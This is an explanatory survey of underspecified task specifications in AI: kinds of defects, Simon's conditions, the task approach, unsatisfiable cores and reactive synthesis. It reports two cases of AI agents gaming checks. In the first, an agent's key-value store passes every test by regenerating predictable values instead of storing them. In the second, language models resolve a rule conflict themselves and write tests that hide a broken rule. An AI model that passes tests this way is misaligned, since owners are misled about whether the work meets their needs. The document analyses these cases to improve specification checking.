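# How AI systems check, reformulate and choose among underspecified task specifications

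## What a task specification is and how it can be defective

A task specification is whatever someone writes or says to tell a system what to achieve. It includes the goal, the constraints on how the system may reach it, and the test of success. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) ranks specifications for a single change to a program from least to most exact. The lowest level is a one-sentence request. The next levels add examples of normal behaviour, then counterexamples and a list of things the change is not supposed to do, then a state machine or decision table. The highest level consists of executable contracts or formal properties, which a computer can test. Most everyday requests to AI systems are at or near the lowest level.

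The intended task is what the person giving the specification wants done, and the specification can differ from it. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, describe a problem by an initial state, goal states that an agent should reach and failure states that it should avoid. The problem becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent, and the assignment includes how the task is communicated. The agent may get a full description in advance, a few hints, or only a reward when it reaches certain states. So a person can have a definite problem in mind and still set a defective task, because the specification doesn't fully convey the problem to the agent.

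### What search and optimisation do

Much of AI consists of methods for solving a task once someone has stated it, and most of these methods are forms of search or optimisation. A search method takes a set of candidates and a criterion that each candidate either passes or fails, and returns a candidate that passes. An optimisation method takes a set of candidates and an objective, which is a function that gives each candidate a number, and returns the candidate with the best number.

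*Variables and Constraints*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on AI, gives the standard form of a search task with constraints. The task has a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints; a solution gives every variable a value and satisfies every constraint. In one example, a factory robot has to schedule casting, drilling and bolting, which start at times C, D and B. Drilling must start before bolting (D < B), casting and drilling must not start together (C ≠ D), and bolting must start three time units after casting (B = C + 3). If each job can start at time 1, 2, 3 or 4, there are 64 combinations of starting times. The last constraint forces C = 1 and B = 4, which leaves D = 2 or D = 3, and a search may return either. An objective such as "start drilling as early as possible" would single out D = 2.

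*Optimization*, a later section of the textbook, points out that an optimisation algorithm has to compare a schedule with others to tell whether it is the best one. Plain search lacks this difficulty, because an algorithm needs only the schedule and the constraints to check whether the schedule satisfies them.

Planning problems are specified in much the same way. In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) writes the classical planning problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, g). Σ lists the possible states, the available actions and the state that each action leads to; s₀ is the initial state; and g is the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in which g holds.

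All of these methods take the specification as given. The textbook *Search Methods in Artificial Intelligence* is explicit about the division of labour: the user defines the goals and describes the domain, including the available moves, and the machine then looks for a solution by trial and error. Suppose that in the factory a casting needs five time units to cool, and the engineer typed 3. The search returns the same schedule as before, and that schedule is a correct solution to the problem as typed. The names of the variables are no help, because to the algorithm a name is a string of bits. (A language model does bring a good deal of knowledge about what words usually mean, so this limit applies to the search procedure more than to every AI system that contains one.)

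The tests developers use to measure AI coding agents rely on the same assumption. *SLR-Eval* (2026) examined the 26 software-engineering benchmarks that accompanied 39 major language-model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, the agent receives a specification that is treated as correct and complete, and the grade depends only on whether the agent's code behaves as specified.

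### Six defects

The simplest defect in a specification is the omission of something that the intended task depends on. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of a storage program whose requirements read "put and get values" but omit that the values must survive a crash. *LHAW* (2026), drawing on agents' failures across 33 tasks, distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context. Agents that lacked information about the expected output produced work that was correct under some interpretation but didn't meet the user's needs. Limits on resources are another common omission. Thórisson and colleagues observe that leaving time and energy out of a task description amounts to assuming that both are infinite.

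An ambiguous specification has more than one reading, where a reading is one definite task that the words could state. "Prioritize VIP traffic", another example from Krentsel and colleagues, may mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team. Ambiguity is similar to missing information, but *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by damaging the same task in both ways. In one example, the complete version asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. Both damaged versions are underspecified, meaning that they leave open a choice that matters to the person who gave the task. A request that doesn't say which of two identical rooms to book also has a gap, but the gap isn't a defect because the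 choice doesn't matter to that person.

Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six damaged ones, on five language models combined with four harnesses (a harness is the software that manages a model's context and its use of tools). Over 20,160 runs, the effect depended heavily on which part of the specification was defective:

- Defective goals lowered the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points relative to the complete version.
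- Defective context made agents process an average of 66,600 more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, with no gain in success.
- Defective constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points.

The first and last figures need careful interpretation. Some runs were unfinished because the agent stopped to ask a question, and the experiment supplied no answers. The compliance score also included rules that the specification had left out, so it partly measures how often an agent guesses an unstated rule. Even so, the result for constraints is more worrying, because the owner of a finished job has no obvious sign that the agent broke a rule.

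A specification can also contradict itself. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, call a specification inconsistent if it requires two properties that cannot both be true. Three or more requirements can also conflict even when every pair is compatible. If the engineer at the factory demands casting before drilling, drilling before bolting, and bolting before casting, any two of these demands can be met together, but not all three.

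Other specifications are consistent but cannot be satisfied in practice. In one term, the University of British Columbia had to fit exams for 30,000 students and 1,700 course sections into 52 time slots and 274 rooms. *Optimization* reports that, given the courses those students were taking, no timetable could satisfy the rule that no student should have two exams at the same time. By the time the university began using an AI system for scheduling, the rule had become a limit of 30 such clashes per section. Whether a task is possible can also depend on the agent that receives it. An agent without access to a booking system cannot book a room, even if the request is complete. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework of abilities for agents that work with people, separates judging whether a task is feasible for a given agent from detecting that an instruction lacks required information.

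A specification can also be so easy to satisfy that it allows a trivial solution nobody wanted. *Designing Agents*, from the same textbook as the exam case, considers a delivery robot told to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The robot can satisfy this instruction by taking everything there. If it cannot reliably tell trash from other objects, this may be the only way to guarantee that no trash remains.

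Krentsel and colleagues report a real case in which an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program kept a single starting number and regenerated them whenever a test requested them. No requirement stated that the program must store the data its clients give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that this requirement had not occurred to them.

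The last kind of defect is a clear specification of the wrong task. Pezzè and Young point out that a specification describes one proposed solution to a problem, and the proposal may fail to achieve its purpose even if everyone understands it in the same way. *SLR-Eval* gives an example from Kubernetes, which assigns programs to the machines in a computing cluster. Some jobs, such as training an AI model, make progress only when all of their parts run at once. Suppose two jobs need four graphics processors each and the cluster has four. If the scheduler gives two processors to each job, each job waits for processors that the other holds. Under one proposed fix, the scheduler would keep placing parts one at a time and would hold the processors for each part until the whole group had a place. The proposal was clear enough for a programmer to build exactly what it described, but two jobs could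 still have ended up holding two processors each.

A planner given only the triple (Σ, s₀, g) cannot notice this kind of defect. Cox compares two block-stacking problems. In one, the goal is to put block A on block B, for no particular reason. In the other, the goal is to put a pyramid on a stack of blocks, because the stack is a house and the pyramid is the roof that keeps out the rain. The classical formulation treats the two alike. Only the researcher knows what the roof is for, so the planner would just as readily put on one that leaks.

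Missing information may well be the most common of these defects, at least in software design. *SLR-Eval* collected the objections that expert reviewers had raised to 58 design proposals for seven open-source projects, including Linux and Python. Omissions made up 58.0% of the deficiencies, and the rest were ambiguities, inconsistencies and designs that would not have solved the problem. AI agents were also worst at finding omissions, with 23 agents finding an average of 22.8% of them. Omissions are probably harder to find because they leave the agent no sentence to examine, as an ambiguity or inconsistency would. The projects eventually accepted all of the sampled proposals after long discussion, so these percentages may differ for documents written more hastily.

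### Checking the solution and checking the specification

In software engineering, verification means comparing a product with its specification, and validation means comparing the product or the specification with what people actually need. Pezzè and Young stress that these are different kinds of comparison. Verification compares two descriptions, so it can be exact and partly mechanical, while validation necessarily involves human judgment.

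Krentsel and colleagues put the distinction into symbols. A developer or agent has requirements R, a model M of the environment in which the program will run, and an evaluator E, such as a set of tests. It revises an implementation P until

E(P, R, M) = pass.

R, M and E stay fixed throughout. The evaluator may be too weak and accept a P that violates R. A sound formal proof that P satisfies R rules out only this error. R may still differ from what people want (the requirement gap), and M may still differ from the real world (the model gap). The key-value store had both gaps because its requirements omitted storage and its test values were more predictable than real ones. Less predictable test values would have made the test more realistic, but R would still have lacked a storage requirement.

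For some narrow tasks, people can certify that the requirement gap is closed. If they only want an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, a specification can state exactly that. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people can't certify this for most systems in an open, changing world. People know some of what they want only tacitly, and they discover more of it when they see results. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one out. Nor can anyone review every case in advance. Checks can still narrow the gap, even if they can't establish with certainty that it is closed.

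Some of those checks don't require knowing what anyone intended. A checker can find a contradiction from the specification alone. Finding an impossible demand also requires facts about the world, such as which students are taking which courses. A program may also be able to detect that a sentence has two readings, or that a system that does nothing would pass the test, but only the person who gave the task can settle which reading is right or whether doing nothing is acceptable. A clear statement of the wrong task may show no sign of trouble until someone compares it with the task's purpose.

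### A hotel booking

Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "Book a room near the conference for three nights, up to $450." The agent finds three hotels with available rooms.

| Hotel | Distance from the conference | Standard | Price per night | Price for three nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 km | comfortable | $140 | $420 |
| B | 0.8 km | comfortable | $190 | $570 |
| C | 1.5 km | basic | $150 | $450 |

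The $450 may be a limit on the whole stay or on each night. "Near" is also vague, but for now we assume it means within 1 km. If the limit is per night, all three hotels are within budget, but A and C are too far away, so only B qualifies. If the limit covers the whole stay, B is $120 over budget and A and C are still too far away, so no hotel qualifies.

A search procedure could handle either reading, returning B for one and reporting failure for the other, but it could not determine which reading to use. The fact that only the nightly limit has a solution does not prove that the user meant it, because the user may not know what hotels near the conference cost. The request also leaves out how much the user cares about comfort, which could decide between A and C if the user would accept a longer journey. It gives no dates either, so a booking for three nights in the wrong month would satisfy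 it as written.

An agent can respond to a request like this in four ways. It can check the request, for example by testing whether any hotel satisfies it, or whether it meets the conditions for a well-structured problem that Herbert Simon listed in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). It can reformulate the task, which changes how the task is represented but not its solutions, or repair it, which changes the task itself. Rewriting a limit of $450 a night as $1,350 for the stay is a reformulation, while extending the permitted distance to 1.5 km is a repair. The agent can try to establish what the user meant, either by asking or by inferring it from evidence such as earlier bookings. And it can choose a hotel that is likely to be acceptable despite some remaining doubt, which it may have to do if the rooms are selling out and the user does not reply.

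## What makes a task well stated

A search procedure needs a task in a particular form before it can start, so one way to check a specification is to test whether it has that form. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could carry it out.
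2. There is a problem space, meaning a way of describing situations, that covers the starting point, the goal and every situation the solver may reach or consider.
3. The problem space also covers the moves from one situation to another, including illegal moves that the solver may want to think about.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent everything the solver can learn about the problem.
5. If the solver has to act in the real world, its description of what each action does is completely accurate.
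6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The sixth condition is about the individual steps, so a problem can meet it and still be very hard to solve. For example, each attempt to open a safe with an unknown combination is quick, even if trying every combination would take years. The hotel request fails the first condition as long as "near" has no definite meaning. It also fails the fifth if another guest can take the last room between the agent's search and its booking.

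Simon thought that a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible. One reason is that whether a problem is well structured depends on the solver as well as the problem, since a computation that is practical for one machine may not be for another.

### Theorem proving and chess

Simon applied the conditions to two problems that look as well structured as any. One is finding a proof of a theorem in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker satisfies condition 1, and condition 5 causes no trouble because the solver doesn't act on the outside world. Conditions 2 and 3 hold only with reservations. For example, a solver may want to work backwards from a formula it hasn't proved yet, although the rules of inference don't allow that as a step in a proof.

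Condition 4 causes the most difficulty. Suppose the task is to decide whether a formula with three variables is provable in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A solver that knows only the axioms and rules has to look for a derivation, while one that also knows about truth tables can check eight rows. Another may get an idea from the proof of a similar theorem. Truth tables and analogies are knowledge about the problem, but they lie outside the space of formulas and derivations. A programmer could add them in advance, but could not add everything else that a resourceful solver might think of. On a literal reading of condition 4, the same theorem can therefore be a well-structured problem for a simple program and an ill-structured one for a mathematician.

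Chess has the same difficulties and two more. The best move is well defined in principle, but computing it is impractical in most positions. A chess program instead picks the move that an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is, rates highest. The program can find that move and still lose, so its test is a substitute for the one in condition 1. Condition 5 fails because the estimates are predictions about a real game, and the opponent's replies may prove them wrong. Simon concluded that chess is well structured while the program considers a single move, but ill structured over a whole game, in which every irrevocable move and reply changes the problem. Chess programs were weak in 1973 and have since overtaken human players, but his argument still holds because strong programs also have to rely on estimates.

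Simon argued that the world hardly ever presents well-structured problems, and that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Judging a specification therefore requires considering who will carry it out. A colleague who sent last week's email may understand "Email the usual people about Friday" perfectly well, but an agent that cannot see that email could not act on the request.

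### The task approach

Simon's conditions cover moves in detail but leave out the purpose of the task. Goncharov, Sviridenko and Vityaev, mathematicians in Novosibirsk, Russia, have developed a definition that includes it. Their 2020 workshop paper, *Task Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, begins with an argument by the philosopher K. F. Samokhvalov. Thirsty people don't necessarily know what would quench their thirst. According to Samokhvalov, knowing a desire means being able to recognise what satisfies it. Similarly, a person understands a task only if they have a criterion of success, a test of whether any proposed solution solves it.

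*The Task-Based Approach* (Nechesov, Vityaev and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a criterion, any output would count as a solution. Its example is the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … . Language models normally answer that the sum has no finite value, but they answer −1 if the user tells them to call it S and subtract S from 2S. The paper takes this as a sign that the models don't understand the limits of the problem. A simpler explanation is that the two questions have different criteria, which makes the example better evidence for the need to state a criterion than for a fault in the models. If the answer has to be the number that the running totals 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on approach, no number passes. Only −1 passes if the answer just has to satisfy S = 1 + 2S.

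For Goncharov and colleagues, a task is defined only if its statement contains four things:

- a model of the domain, with a language for describing it and the known facts, data and hypotheses;
- a query, which is the question to answer or the goal to reach;
- a criterion for when the query has an answer;
- the context and purpose, including what the person expects from the result and what to do if the answer is negative.

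The last part is easy to forget. The hotel request, for example, has no instruction for what to do if no hotel qualifies. A user who adds "if nothing is close enough, find something on a direct bus line" supplies one, and also reveals that the point of "near" is an easy journey. *Is Task-Based AI the Missing Link Between Human and Machine Reasoning?* (Goncharov, Vityaev and colleagues, 2026) gives a later version with six parts: goal, input, constraints, output, verification criterion and an ontology (a formal vocabulary for the domain). This list separates the constraints from the goal, but it has no separate entry for the context or for what to do after a negative answer.

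In mathematics the usual criterion is a proof. Simon's first condition needs only a proof checker, which can be outside the formal system. The 2020 paper is stricter and requires the system itself to establish that a proof solves the task. Yuri Ershov and Samokhvalov had argued that only weak systems, to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't apply, can do this.

### A query worked through

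In the formal version, which the group calls semantic modelling, solving a task means making a logical formula true. *Task-Based Approach to Digital Transformations* (Vityaev, Sviridenko and Rofe, 2025) starts with a base model, a collection of objects with functions and relations that a computer can calculate, together with lists of those objects. Formulas then define the terms of the domain. The query is a formula with one or more free variables, which act as blanks, and a solution is a set of constants that makes the formula true when they fill the blanks.

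For the hotel booking, the base model could contain a list of hotels H = ⟨A, B, C⟩, a list of nights N = ⟨1, 2, 3⟩, the distance d(h) of hotel h from the conference in kilometres, and the price p(h, n) of a room at hotel h on night n. A definition adds that near(h) means d(h) ≤ 1. If the $450 is a limit for each night, the query is

near(h) ∧ ∀n ∈ N: p(h, n) ≤ 450,

where ∧ means "and", and ∀n ∈ N means "for every n in the list N". The blank is h, and any hotel in H can fill it. Hotels A and C fail near(h). Hotel B passes it and costs $190 on each of the three nights, so h = B is the only solution. If the $450 covers the whole stay, the query becomes

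near(h) ∧ p(h, 1) + p(h, 2) + p(h, 3) ≤ 450.

Three nights at B cost $570, so this query has no solution.

A query can also have several solutions. If near(h) meant d(h) ≤ 1.5, both B and C would satisfy the query with the nightly limit. Goncharov and colleagues say that the criterion must then include a rule for choosing the best answer in the context. A user who wants the cheapest room needs a further clause requiring that the stay at h cost no more than the stay at any other qualifying k in H. This clause selects C, at $450. A clause requiring the shortest walk would select B instead.

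### Bounded quantifiers

"For every" and "there is" are quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over the items of a given list (or over the list's initial segments), as "∀n ∈ N" does. An unbounded "there is" may range over an infinite collection, and a program searching for an example may never finish if none exists. With a bounded quantifier, the program only has to go through the list. For three hotels and three nights, the first hotel query takes at most nine price comparisons, and with 1,000 hotels it takes at most 3,000. The clause about the cheapest room compares hotels in pairs, so 1,000 hotels give up to a million pairs.

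In general, k quantifiers over lists of n items give about nᵏ combinations to check. For a fixed k, this is polynomial in n, which computer scientists usually consider manageable. Nechesov and colleagues write that bounded quantifiers guarantee a polynomial check, which is true if the query stays the same while the lists grow, but not if the query can grow too. With 40 quantifiers, even lists of two items give about a trillion combinations. Ospichev and Ponomarev (2018), in *On the complexity of formulas in semantic programming*, proved that the check is polynomial for any fixed number of bounded quantifiers. Without a restriction on the quantifiers, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems are thought to need more than polynomial time.

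A bound is also of little use if the list is enormous. *The Expressiveness of Looping Terms in the Semantic Programming* (Goncharov, Ospichev and colleagues, 2019) studies formulas that can contain instructions for building a list by recursion. A short instruction that doubles a list 30 times turns one item into more than a billion, and a quantifier over the result still counts as bounded. If a formula can use one such list to control how often another doubles, the check can take longer than 2ⁿ steps, then 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and so on without limit. By contrast, an instruction to find the first item in a list with some property doesn't put the check in a harder complexity class. The difficulty of a check therefore depends as much on which instructions the language allows as on the bounds.

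### The goal paradox

A solution that is quick to check may not be quick to find. A program can rapidly check an exam timetable like the University of British Columbia's for clashes, but 1,700 course sections and 52 time slots allow 52¹⁷⁰⁰ possible timetables. Goncharov and colleagues call this the goal paradox: a criterion for having reached a goal contains no knowledge of how to reach it. It isn't strictly a paradox, because there is no contradiction in recognising a solution that one can't produce. Simon's conditions narrow the gap between recognising a solution and producing one by requiring a description of the available moves. The four-part definition doesn't explicitly require such a description.

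Goncharov and colleagues use the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin's theory of functional systems to explain how people and animals bridge the gap. In this theory, a need such as hunger makes an animal recall how it has satisfied that need before and in what circumstances each method worked. The animal rules out methods that don't suit the present situation and chooses a plan. It also predicts the result of each stage, and revises the plan if a result doesn't match. Vityaev and colleagues add that emotions supply estimates of each plan's required effort and chance of success, which a utility function could represent in a machine.

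For a booking agent, this would mean reusing the steps of an earlier successful booking and checking the outcome of each step. That is sensible when the agent has relevant experience. When there is none, Vityaev and colleagues say that the animal gains it by trial and error. The theory is therefore of little help with unfamiliar tasks, where the goal paradox is most troublesome.

### Having a criterion and having the right one

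The task approach works well as a test for missing criteria. Writing near(h) as a formula requires choosing a distance, and the writer must also decide whether the $450 applies to each night or to the total. Writing the query reveals that these choices are needed, but not which ones the user would make.

The statement of purpose could help a reader check the criterion. A person who knows that the user wants an easy journey may notice that a limit of 1 km is a poor way to express that. But the formal version uses the context only to select among solutions that already satisfy the query, and has no step that compares the criterion with the purpose.

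*Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming* (Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues, 2022) uses the task approach to describe a session of cognitive behavioural therapy. The task is to reach a diagnosis, and the session formally fails if the therapist doesn't identify one. Kolonin and colleagues observe that a formal failure can mean three things: the therapist missed a real problem, the client had no problem, or the conversation cured it. The third is the best possible outcome, but the criterion counts it as a failure. They noticed this because they knew the purpose of therapy, which the task definition didn't need to include to be complete.

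Samokhvalov's thirst example also doesn't fit the formal version well. Thirsty people can recognise relief but may not be able to describe it beforehand, and a query has to be written before the search begins. Similarly, many people who give tasks to AI systems will know a good holiday plan or logo when they see one, but may not be able to describe it in advance. On Samokhvalov's account they have a criterion, but a program can't apply it without them.

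For the same reason, Nechesov and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explicit criteria keep AI systems from hallucinating, or stating falsehoods as facts. Checking an answer against a model of the domain can reject answers that conflict with the model, but it doesn't close the requirement gap or the model gap. A language model that translates the request into a formula can also hallucinate during the translation.

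### Theorems and demonstrations

The results about bounded quantifiers are theorems, but the practical claims need experiments, and so far the papers mostly offer demonstrations. *Task approach* (Vityaev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2023) presents several software platforms with examples of problems they have solved. The 2025 paper by Vityaev and colleagues applies the approach to running a city, using diagrams of how the parts would fit together. Nechesov and colleagues report an impact in more than 12 industries, including fraud prevention and medical diagnosis, but give no measurements. The abstract of the 2026 paper mentions validation across diverse domains, also without figures. Neither of the 2025 papers compares systems that receive tasks in this form with systems that receive ordinary requests, so neither shows whether the extra work is worthwhile.

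Nechesov and colleagues propose a way to measure the intelligence of AI systems, but report no results from it. Two systems attempt the same tasks, and the one that does better on more of them ranks higher. The resulting order can be inconsistent, although they state that it is consistent. Suppose three systems place in the order X, Y, Z on one task, Y, Z, X on a second, and Z, X, Y on a third. X then beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so none of them ranks highest.

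## Checking a formal specification for contradictions and trivial solutions

Once someone has written a specification as formulas, a program can check it for certain defects without knowing what the writer intended. The most basic check is for satisfiability, which means that at least one solution meets all the requirements. The hotel request, for example, isn't satisfiable if the $450 is for the whole stay. When there is no solution, the user also needs to know which requirements conflict, especially if the specification has dozens of them.

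### Finding a core

A core is a set of requirements that no solution can meet together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest satisfiable. The usual way to find one is by deletion, which Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, trace back to work by Chinneck and Dravnieks in 1991:

1. Take one requirement out of the unsatisfiable set and test the others.
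2. If the others are still unsatisfiable, discard the requirement. If they are satisfiable, put it back.
3. Repeat until every requirement has had one turn. The remaining requirements form a core.

The algorithm needs to test each requirement only once, because it puts a requirement back only if the set is satisfiable without it, and discarding other requirements later can't make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable.

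Suppose the user also asked for a comfortable room. The list of hotels and prices stays fixed, and the algorithm tests the four requirements in turn:

| Taken out | Still required | Hotels that qualify | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| comfortable | within 1 km, $450 in total, three nights | none | discard |
| within 1 km | $450 in total, three nights | A and C | put back |
| $450 in total | within 1 km, three nights | B | put back |
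| three nights | within 1 km, $450 in total | B, for one or two nights | put back |

Distance, budget and number of nights form the core. The user learns that comfort is not part of the conflict and that relaxing any one of the other three could resolve it. The algorithm can't determine which one the user would rather relax.

A specification can have several cores, and the order of deletion determines which one the algorithm finds. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2017) gives an example with four logical formulas, which could describe a hotel room: (1) it includes breakfast, (2) it doesn't include breakfast, (3) it has a balcony, and (4) it doesn't have both breakfast and a balcony. Requirements 1 and 2 form a core, and so do 1, 3 and 4. If the algorithm deletes requirement 2 first, it finds the larger core, and if it deletes 3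 first, it finds the smaller one. The number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of requirements, so listing them all is often impractical.

Language models have made it easier to apply such checks to ordinary requests. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a system in which language models write formal readings of a request and solvers test them. One request asked for a product-launch email and gave ten instructions. In 12 seconds the system proved that no email could satisfy the literal reading, and it returned six instructions that couldn't all be met together. The email needed a greeting and three sentences about features, each followed by a sentence about a benefit, for a total of seven, but its body had to have fewer than seven sentences. A language model acting as a judge had passed three emails on every instruction because it assumed that the greeting didn't count, which Shashank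 considers defensible. The solver had found a real contradiction in the literal reading, but only the writer of the request could say whether that reading was right.

### Proving that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan by following its steps. But when a planner finds no plan, it may not have searched for long enough, because there may be no limit on how long a plan can be. Proving that the task is impossible therefore requires another method.

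One way to show that no plan can reach a goal is to find an invariant that contradicts it. An invariant is a property that is true in the initial state and that no action can make false. Suppose a robot must enter a locked room, and the only key is inside. The invariant is "the robot is outside, the key is inside and the door is locked", which is true at the start. Driving around outside doesn't change it, unlocking the door requires the key, and picking up the key requires the robot to be inside. The goal contradicts this invariant, so no plan of any length can work.

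*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends this method to plan costs. To prove that no plan costs less than B, a planner supplies an invariant that covers the state and the cost so far. The proof must show that the invariant holds initially, when the cost is zero, and that any goal state satisfying it has a cost of at least B.

Such proofs can be much longer than plans. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) report in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a proof of impossibility can be exponentially long in the worst case for most relevant kinds of planning, unless two classes of problems widely thought to differ are the same. A proof may also be unhelpful to the person who set the task. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) argues that proof certificates don't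 make the reason for failure understandable, and looks for waypoints that every plan would have to pass through. In the locked-room example, holding the key is such a waypoint, and "the robot can never get the key" explains the failure better than a list of facts that every action preserves.

### Systems that respond to an environment

A lift or a payment system has to keep responding to events that it doesn't control. Engineers often specify such systems in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens over an endless sequence of steps. Three of its operators are enough here:

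- X p means that p holds at the next step.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.

The combination GF p means that p holds infinitely often, because at every step there is another occurrence to come.

Ye and Ruess (2024), in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, give a specification with one input, a, and one output, b:

G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X ¬b).

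The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", a means that a visitor presses a doorbell, and b means that the bell rings. Every press must lead to a ring at the next step, and every ring must be followed by a silent step. The specification is satisfiable because it can be met when the visitor presses the button only once. But if the visitor presses it at steps 1 and 2, the first press requires a ring at step 2 and therefore silence at step 3, while the second press requires a ring at step 3, so no doorbell can meet the specification in this case.

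A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it whatever its environment does. The doorbell specification is therefore satisfiable but not realizable. To check realizability, a program treats the specification as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification, and the specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that always wins. A winning strategy for the environment, called a counterstrategy, proves that the specification is unrealizable.

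Shashank found the same kind of defect in a request for a checkout program. Orders of $50 or more ship free, and adding an item must never lower the total a customer pays. With the $4.99 shipping fee, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, but a $50.00 order costs only $50.00. The rules conflict only if a customer has carts on both sides of the threshold, but the program can't control what customers buy. The solver found the conflict in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code was written, by testing pairs of purchases around the numbers in the rules. A simpler search, which tried situations that triggered each rule, missed it.

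Three language models also noticed the conflict when they wrote the program. Each resolved it in its own way and wrote between 134 and 745 tests. Every program passed all its tests but broke one of the original rules. The tests could not reveal this because they were based on the same resolution of the conflict as the code.

### Two programs sharing a resource

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use an example in which two programs share a resource, such as a printer. An arbiter decides when each may use it. The inputs r₁ and r₂ are requests from the two programs, and the outputs g₁ and g₂ grant them access. A third input, a, is true when the resource is available. The specification has three requirements:

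- φ₁ = G(r₁ → F g₁): the arbiter eventually grants every request from program 1.
- φ₂ = G(r₂ → F g₂): the arbiter eventually grants every request from program 2.
- φ₃ = G(¬a → ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂): the arbiter grants nothing while the resource is unavailable.

These requirements are satisfiable. If the resource is always available, for example, the arbiter can grant every request at once. But they are not realizable, because the environment can send r₁ and then keep a false forever, which prevents the arbiter from ever granting a request it must eventually grant.

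The deletion algorithm also works here if it tests for realizability instead of satisfiability. Without φ₁, the environment can still win by sending r₂, so the algorithm discards φ₁. Without φ₂, only φ₃ is left, and an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it, so the algorithm keeps φ₂. Without φ₃, the arbiter can grant everything, so the algorithm keeps φ₃ too. The core is {φ₂, φ₃}. If the algorithm tries removing φ₂ first, it finds the other core, {φ₁, φ₃}. Dropping φ₃ would remove both conflicts because it is in both cores, while dropping only φ₁ would leave one. Another repair is to assume GF a, meaning that the resource is available infinitely often. This works if the arbiter can see a before it decides. If it has to decide first, the environment can make the resource unavailable whenever the arbiter grants access.

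In this example, a fixed sequence of inputs defeats every arbiter. Sometimes the environment has to react to the system's outputs instead. Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider a system that must choose each output before it sees the input, where the two must always match. No fixed sequence of inputs defeats every such system, because some system would happen to match it. An environment that always chooses the opposite of the output defeats them all.

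### The cost of checking, and GR(1)

Checking whether an arbitrary formula of linear temporal logic is realizable can take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent grows exponentially with the length of the formula. For scale, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) explains that the classical method first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of inputs and outputs and tracks whether it satisfies the formula. The method then solves a game on that automaton, but the translation is usually the bottleneck.

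GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted class of specifications that avoids this translation. It contains assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each of them may describe the initial state, a relation between one step and the next, or something that must happen infinitely often. The part about the long run has the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ),

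so if the environment keeps making every aᵢ true, the system must keep making every gⱼ true. Here the a's and g's stand for any conditions on the current state.

Because the form is simple, an algorithm can work directly on the states of the game. It first treats every state as winning. For each gⱼ, it works backwards from the states in which the system can make gⱼ true, adding states from which the system can force the game closer to those states or can wait while the environment leaves some aᵢ false. It then removes any state that this search leaves out for at least one gⱼ, and repeats until nothing changes. The specification is realizable if the system can start in a remaining state whatever the environment does first.

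*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that the number of backward steps in this procedure is only quadratic. The number of states can still be large, since 20 variables with two values each give about a million. Ehlers and Khalimov give the overall complexity as singly exponential in the number of variables. However, GR(1) is a less expressive language, and it can't express requirements such as "Eventually the robot always stays in a stable zone." Other requirements only need rewriting. The arbiter's φ₁ doesn't have the right form, but an engineer can add a variable that records whether a request is outstanding and require that variable to be false infinitely often.

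### Cores in practice

Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, tested how quickly a computer can find cores of GR(1) specifications. One of their examples is a lift that serves three floors. It must start on the first floor, visit every floor infinitely often and not move up when nobody has pressed a button. If nobody ever presses one, the lift can never leave the first floor. All six cores of the full specification contain the rule against moving up without a request, so relaxing that rule is the only way to fix the specification by changing a single guarantee.

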